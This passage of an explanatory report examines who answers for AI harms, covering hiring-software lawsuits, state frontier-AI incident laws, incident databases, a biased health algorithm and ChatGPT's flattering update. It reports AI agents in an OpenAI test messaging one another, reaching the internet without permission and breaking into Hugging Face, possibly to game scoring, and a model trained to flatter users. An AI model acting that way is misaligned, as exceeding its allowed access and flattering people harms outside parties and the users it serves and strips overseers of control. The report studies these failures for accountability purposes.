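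Whether applicants can sue as a group also affects what they can prove. At one employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants, a gap between selection rates of 50% and 45% could easily be due to chance. Across 50 such employers, the same gap is about five times its standard error and is almost certainly real. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if Lin breaks up the age group, Workday wants the members to be free to sue separately. A single applicant could still demand data about other people, but she would have to pay lawyers and statisticians to analyze it for a claim over one lost job.

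Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The company told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. If so, Workday looks for the failure and could fix it, but the public has only its word for the results. There have been few other lawsuits of this kind. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, say this may be because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

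### The federal government stops looking

In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law covered Workday. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and that September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

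An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and private plaintiffs still use the theory, as those in Mobley's case do. But one lawyer on a later episode of *The Class Action Weekly Wire* described the order as outlawing the theory, at least for the EEOC. The change matters most for the first two tests. The EEOC could investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone had enough evidence to sue. A rejected applicant can't, so she has to suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and survive a motion to dismiss before she sees any data.

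The administration's National Policy Framework for AI, published in March 2026, does not replace this work. Smith lists its seven subjects as child protection, community safeguards around AI infrastructure, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and federal preemption of state laws. She notes that it omits algorithmic bias and discrimination. Preemption would have Congress override state rules, which Smith fears would threaten New York City's bias audits of hiring software and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

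Smith is a critic of the framework, but her explanation of the gap fits the evidence better than the idea that officials focused too much on attackers. David Sacks, who helped lead work on the framework, called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Someone who believes that correcting for bias makes a model less truthful will leave bias correction out of a safety plan as readily as out of a security plan.

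### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software companies answer for more kinds of accident by explicitly treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

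The directive also treats attacked and unattacked products in much the same way. A manufacturer can be liable if a car's steering software fails by itself and causes a crash. If a hacker causes the crash by exploiting a security hole that made the car defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker. For physical harm, this is close to what critics of attacker-centered thinking want.

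The directive doesn't help the women in the hiring example. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of personal data files. Its recitals say that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those other claims easier, citing discrimination in recruitment as an example. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A rejected applicant in Europe can still sue the employer under equal-treatment law, which already requires the employer to justify its decision once she shows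 facts that suggest discrimination. The withdrawal matters more for her if she wants to sue the vendor.

### What the new state laws count as an incident

Several American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, with some duties starting in 2027 and the rest in 2028. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in almost the same words, as the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show.

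| Reportable incident | Does it need a human attacker? | Does somebody have to be hurt first? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (its internal settings), or changing or stealing them | Usually | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | For help with weapons, usually; for a model that acts alone or escapes control, no | Yes, unless the damage is over $1 billion |
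| Loss of control of a model | No | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | No | No, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Misalignment is therefore well represented in these laws, and California's legislators wrote that they were concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But the laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Discrimination usually harms people one decision at a time, so it would not qualify even if the total harm were enormous. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes an ordinary hiring model.

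The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a hard case because nobody died. It would probably have to count under the last row of the table, so regulators would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and whether the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. California's law was already in force, but the state keeps these reports out of its public records, and its first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027.

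Earlier versions were broader. A New York State Senate draft covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as well as accidental release of a model and serious failures of its controls, if the event gave evidence of increased risk. The Hugging Face break-in fits that wording much better. National Law Review lists similar events in its summary of the Act before the March 2026 amendment. In California, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the State Assembly.

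These changes also removed some incidents involving attackers. New York's draft would have required a report of any model theft that increased the risk of serious harm, but the final law generally requires a report only after an injury. The legislators seem to have raised the threshold for every kind of incident, so a focus on attackers doesn't explain the change.

Judged by the tests of ownership, the three state laws provide better for reporting problems than for fixing them. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Members of the public can report too, though officials don't have to review those reports. New York's new office is in its Department of Financial Services. New York's draft law would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law mainly requires developers to publish a safety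 plan and follow it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million in California, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims can't sue under the New York or Illinois laws.

New York's Act also leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. That is reasonable, since the developer may be right, but it means that a developer can comply fully with the law while denying responsibility for the harm. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have gone further by protecting developers that had published certain safety documents from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. Carelessness alone would not have made them liable.

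### Who is responsible inside companies

Laws usually name a company as responsible, and the company then has to assign the job to someone. The consulting firm McKinsey asked about this in a July 2024 online survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries, published in 2025 as *The State of AI*. Among respondents whose organizations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw AI governance and 17% said the board did. On average, they named two leaders in charge. The percentages are rough because McKinsey sells advice on AI and respondents described their own employers.

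Privacy departments have taken on much of the work. In a 2024 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 69% of chief privacy officers said they had acquired responsibility for AI governance. The result suggests that companies often add AI to an existing job, but the sample consists of people who run privacy programs, so it can't show how often the job went to a security chief or a lawyer instead. A privacy officer would know whether the hiring company may lawfully keep applicants' files, but might never have compared selection rates.

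Neither survey covered whether the person in charge could withdraw a model, which the third test requires. The Illinois law may produce better evidence. From 2028 it will require the largest frontier developers to hire independent auditors, who must assess how the company designates and "empowers" the senior staff responsible for compliance. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit. No comparable audit applies to the employers and small vendors responsible for most hiring software.

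### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. But he argued that individual officials can still be responsible for what they did or failed to prevent.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming, design, testing, hospital procedures and the company's slow response to complaints all contributed, so blaming a single programmer would have been wrong. Nissenbaum also criticized software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while refusing liability for what the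 programs did.

Several people can each contribute to the harm that hiring software causes. Suppose a vendor's model scores equally qualified men and women, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the women's average is slightly lower. Each employer then sets the minimum score an applicant needs.

| Men the employer selects | Women the employer selects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
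| 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.77 |

The first two employers pass the American 0.8 rule of thumb, and the third fails it with the same model. The vendor can truthfully say that its scores caused no trouble at the other two companies, and the third employer that it only wanted the best 5% and didn't know the scores were skewed, so the women are left with no one who admits to the problem. Workday's argument that its customers configure the software is strong, but the difference in scores is present at all three companies, and only the vendor can remove it.

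Nissenbaum proposed holding software producers strictly liable, without requiring proof of who was careless. The new European directive does this for injuries. American law already lets applicants sue the third employer for discrimination without proving a motive, so someone is answerable for that failure. But that employer can't retrain the model, and if Workday's view prevails in March, the vendor that can retrain it may not have to.

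## What incident databases show about intent

Derek Mobley's rejections are on the public record because he sued, but most harms from AI never reach a court. Researchers who want to know how many are deliberate therefore use incident databases, which volunteers and software compile mainly from news stories. In the largest databases, deliberate harm accounts for roughly two-fifths to half of the incidents. These shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm happens, because a faked video is much easier to report on than a model that selects too few women.

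### How the main collections gather cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which records any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) cite Uber test cars that ran red lights as a near harm. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether to accept it. Most reports come from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they have read about an incident rather than searching for cases.

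The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same incidents. A language model reads the AIID's reports and labels each incident by subject, severity and cause, including whether somebody or something caused it on purpose. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, also automated the collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI led to harm, which the OECD calls incidents, and those in which it plausibly could, which it calls hazards. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in the monitor (AIM) when the AIID had 1,460.

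AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It listed 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and causes disruption or loss. That definition excludes gradual harms that stay hidden, such as a hiring model that has favored men for five years without public notice.

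### How much of the recorded harm is deliberate

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database are intentional. The database's other labels are "unintentional" and "other". As in MIT's list of possible risks, the intentional actor can be an AI system, so not all of the intentional incidents involve a human attacker.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM incident databases. They discarded AIM reports in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model then assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk.

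| Collection | Incidents | Deliberate | What counts as deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 | About half | Harm that a person or an AI system caused intentionally |
| Three databases combined | 9,001 | 43% (3,828) | Misuse by people, such as fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation |
| The part of the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings | 1,901 | 8% | The same as for the 9,001 |

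Failures and limitations of the AI systems made up 13% of the 9,001. The remaining 44% covered discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, unsafe reliance on AI, and social and economic harm. Most of these harms don't require an attacker, but some involve one. For example, in April 2026 hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them other people's Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues class this under security because the hackers attacked the AI system itself. They also class a single fake political video as misinformation if nobody has identified who made it, so the label can depend on how much a reporter found out.

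The 8% covers incidents in which a company involved had filed risk reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the event. The share is so low partly because 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases had no provider or deployer on record. A story about a voice-cloning scam, for example, may not include the name of the scammer or the software. Misuse can therefore lack an owner too, since knowing that somebody meant harm doesn't show which company could have prevented it.

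### Whether misuse has grown with generative tools

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, though its summary doesn't give the yearly percentages. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also took a larger share each year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and deepfake video is the most common purpose. The share of incidents in which a system wasn't capable or reliable enough fell over the same years.

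System failures still rose among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, from about 23 a year between 2016 and 2019 (92 in total) to about 140 a year between January 2024 and September 2026 (378 in total). This group includes some attacks on AI systems, but most of the cases are errors.

Total reports are also rising quickly, and Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that the AIID's incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count combines how willing people are to report, how many people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They separated the last two for conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

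| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 |

The harm has no attacker, and by these estimates its total grew while each conversation became safer. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbot, but better data would hardly close the gap between 12 database entries and 4 million conversations.

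Mengesha and colleagues couldn't do the same for deepfake scams, because scammers don't publish how many people they try to cheat. Cheap tools for copying voices and faces have very likely led to more fraud, and the databases support that. But they can't show how much of the increase is due to more attempts, more successful attempts or more press coverage.

### Which harms become news stories

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it relevant. Because a harm has to pass every step, the losses compound. Suppose a deepfake of a politician has a 90% chance of passing each step, and a lender's biased credit model has a 50% chance. About 53% of the deepfakes would reach the database, but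 only 1.6% of the biased models. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 deepfakes for every biased model.

Incident databases are probably more likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims than slow harms spread across poor or remote communities. But they can also undercount attacks, because failed attacks often go unreported and governments may suppress cases that involve terrorism.

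Repeated coverage can also distort the counts. In March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The AIID's editors group reports by incident, so a widely reported case counts once. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

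The opposite distortion affects harms that involve many people. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues describe the choice between recording this as one incident and recording one for each family. It is also unclear when the harm began or ended. The AIID's editors include harms to society as a whole, but say these are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. They face the same difficulty with long-running disinformation campaigns, even though these have a perpetrator.

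Another OECD study, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the stories into 14 themes with rising, intermittent or declining shares of coverage. This is a sensible use of the material because news databases measure shares of coverage.

### How coders decide what was intended

News stories often leave motives unclear, so whoever classifies an incident has to judge intent. People did much of the early classification, but it was slow. In 2024, the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, and its two main sets of human-assigned labels covered 214 and 188 of them. Language models can label every incident and relabel them whenever researchers change the categories.

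The models' accuracy is less clear. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method behind the MIT tracker. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The checks did not cover intent. One page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site says the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but another says nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

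Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Their main model scored 0.92 against a human coder across all labels on 100 incidents. On the type of risk, a label that largely separates misuse from failure, the main model and a second model scored 0.88 to 0.90 against each other. These scores are high, but the human check was small, and both models came from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes. Coders can also agree on a wrong label because the news story they read is wrong.

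### Why the hiring model may leave no entry

If 100,000 qualified women and 100,000 qualified men apply, the hiring model selects 5,000 fewer women than men. This harm has to go through the same six steps as a deepfake to get into an incident database.

It will probably fail at the first step, because a rejected woman can't see the gap in selection rates, or at the second, because she may not know that software scored her. If the company compares the rates, it can keep the result to itself. A reporter would then need a leak, a lawsuit or an outside study to write a story.

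Outside studies add some cases to incident databases. In 2020, Stanford researchers compared how well speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed Black and white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The databases include this case because the researchers could buy access to the products and test them on their own recordings. Testing an employer's private hiring model would be much harder.

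If the hiring gap did make the news, it would probably become one database entry, counted the same as one fake video. The version in which a contractor doctored the training data would be more likely to be reported, because the security team might find the altered records and call the police, and a prosecution would give reporters a culprit and a date. A coder would label that case intentional, so only the deliberate version would be likely to affect the statistics.

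### What companies disclose

Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, less than 2%, in their SEC filings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that when developers keep incident records internal, outsiders can't analyze the causes or hold the developers accountable.

SEC rules require listed companies to describe the risks that would matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each company had named the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news and information people rely on, and concentration of power. The rate for fraud and scams was 58%, lower than for system failures, even though fraud and scams always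 have a perpetrator.

Cost to the company explains this pattern better than intent does. A car crash can lead to a recall and a lawsuit against the manufacturer, while a deepfake advertisement on a social network mostly hurts the person it deceives. Allmendinger and colleagues studied filings, not costs, so they can't confirm this, and what counts as a match in a filing may be little more than a general sentence that AI could produce biased or inaccurate results. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that harms are neglected mainly because they lack an attacker.

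### What an equivalent of a CVE number would need

Security specialists have better records. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly reported weakness in a product its own number, so researchers, customers and manufacturers can be sure they mean the same one. The program partly inspired the AIID, but an AIID number identifies a reported event, while a CVE number identifies a weakness whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm.

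Breach laws add a responsible party besides the thief. Every American state requires organizations to notify people when certain personal data they hold are stolen, even though someone else committed the crime. In 2018 the company formerly known as Yahoo paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to disclose a huge breach to investors.

An equivalent number for the hiring gap would have to refer to the vendor's model and version. Then, if the same scores produced a ratio of 0.90 at one employer and 0.77 at another, both results would be evidence of the same flaw. The AIID's editors have proposed a similar approach for incidents, using "variants" to group repeated harms that the same system causes in the same way. The record should also name the provider and the deployer separately, as Allmendinger and colleagues do, because each can fix different things.

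The record would also have to include harms shown by a rate rather than a specific event. Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone counting AI harms first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, what harm to count and over what period. For the hiring model, this would mean counting how many more of the qualified women who applied this year would have been selected at the men's rate. The company could calculate that number, 5,000 out of 100,000, from its own files.

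Finally, someone would have to be required to do the counting. A breach law can apply once a company discovers a theft, but the hiring gap has no such moment of discovery. Paeth and colleagues noted in 2024 that Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to report algorithmic discrimination. But in May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific duties to report incidents only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. No EU body has to combine or publish the reports, so even if a vendor reported the gap there, it might not appear in any public database.

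## Three failures traced to whoever was responsible

An incident database can record that an AI system hurt people but rarely shows who noticed first, who could have fixed the system and who had to answer for it. Finding that out usually requires access to a company's data or staff. Investigators had this access in three well-known cases: a health algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

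### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and use software to choose who gets it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), one such algorithm, Impact Pro, offered Black patients less help than equally sick white patients, and UnitedHealth Group sold it through its subsidiary Optum. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

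The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of patients above the cutoff. To estimate what the share should have been, the researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%.

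The developers had left race out of the algorithm's data, but they had the algorithm predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because poverty, distance and mistrust of doctors keep some of them from getting care.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same patients and changed only the thing to be predicted.

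| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients would choose the top row. All three measures of who needs help are defensible, but one nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

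Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they had the final say for many patients. Of the people who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. This supports the worry that a person who reviews decisions one at a time won't see a gap between groups.

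Patients couldn't see one another's scores. Outside researchers found the fault, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers and the company had the algorithm predict a mix of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from a trial on stored data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later got help. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the team was still working with the developer on a solution.

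On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth's chief executive to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* described the letter as the first step in an investigation and noted that New York law bars insurers from relying on discriminatory algorithms. UnitedHealth defended the model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study supports this, but the regulators had objected to using past spending to judge what patients needed. Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden also asked federal agencies about bias in health algorithms and proposed a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. UnitedHealth had to explain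 itself, but it is unclear whether it ever paid a penalty.

An attacker-centered review would have missed this fault, because nobody had tampered with the data or the model. But the people who had overlooked it worked outside security. The Society of Actuaries, too, judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. To find the fault, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. An ordinary bias check could have passed Impact Pro, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same.

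### What American health rules have changed since

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that comes closer to making someone responsible for this failure. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it forbids hospitals and insurers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital would probably have had to identify it. But race wasn't an input, so identifying the tool would have given the hospital little reason to compare Black and white patients.

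Hospitals had to comply with the rule by May 2025. By then, it was already less clear how HHS meant to enforce it, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. After a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination.

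Two later decisions weaken those protections for a case like Impact Pro. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that in October 2026 HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact is the theory that fits the case, because nobody at Optum appears to have set out to disadvantage Black patients. Later that month an HHS office dropped requirements for developers of certified health software to supply background information about decision tools and manage their risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Developers may still have duties under other discrimination laws and their contracts, but a hospital that wanted to know what its software predicts would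 have to rely more on asking the developer.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Over the weekend the company saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

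OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked harmless, weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The real product failed in much the same way as the invented chatbot that got the most thumbs-up with the fewest correct answers.

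OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. The update generally did well on automated tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no release test for flattery.

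Some expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but the numbers were good. OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions. They released it, which the company later called "the wrong call".

This case is the best evidence of the three for critics of attacker-centered thinking, because OpenAI has said in writing that the tests able to block a release mostly looked for malicious users. But the emphasis on attackers can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for the model's behavior discouraged it. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. People inside the company were looking for the problem, but none of them could stop a release because of it. The managers also had a commercial reason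 to believe the good numbers, since happy users come back.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery and let problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation thin, but he compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The comparison is fair, because OpenAI was applying the habits of security and reliability engineers to a failure that had no attacker. But OpenAI was judging its own conduct, and nobody outside could check whether it kept its promises.

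Withdrawing the update didn't end the harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the company's account, cited magazine reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that such cases had begun before April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) covered the subject in July, after newspaper reporting on users sent "spiraling" by conversations with a chatbot.

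Lawsuits then brought in outsiders with power over the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. He died before the April update came out, so the suit concerns the model's general behavior. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing among other things that he had misused the product. That defense gives the user the role an adversary has in a threat model, even though he harmed himself.

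California also passed SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. The law addresses the most dangerous thing an overly agreeable chatbot can do, but developers still mostly decide for themselves how to handle less dangerous cases, such as a chatbot praising a ruinous business plan.

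### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI also published a technical report that traces the problem back to May.

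| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on a shared internal service, and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had taken over | Shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing |
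| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement, and asked as a customer whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Were still getting into more of OpenAI's internal systems | Followed up a new alert, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's security staff had already found the intrusion and begun responding to it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack.

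Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Hugging Face could close its own security holes, but only OpenAI could stop the agents or change how it trained them. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had done most of the damage.

An attacker-centered process caught this failure twice, at Hugging Face and, earlier, at OpenAI on 27 June, eleven days before the agents' July escape to the internet. People who think security methods can cover failures without an attacker can point to the OpenAI alert, because the monitoring tool could flag the network probing whether a person or a program was doing it. The mistake came after the alert. The on-call staff traced the activity to a test in which the agents were supposed to be hacking, which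 may have made it look less alarming than it was. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the agents' messages to one another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, finds gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and says the question of which standards the industry should adopt is still open. As for ownership, OpenAI was looking for this kind of failure and had the power to stop it, but reports of it didn't reach the people who would have acted.

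OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, for an independent analysis. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. The public account of what OpenAI missed therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

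### Containment failure or misalignment

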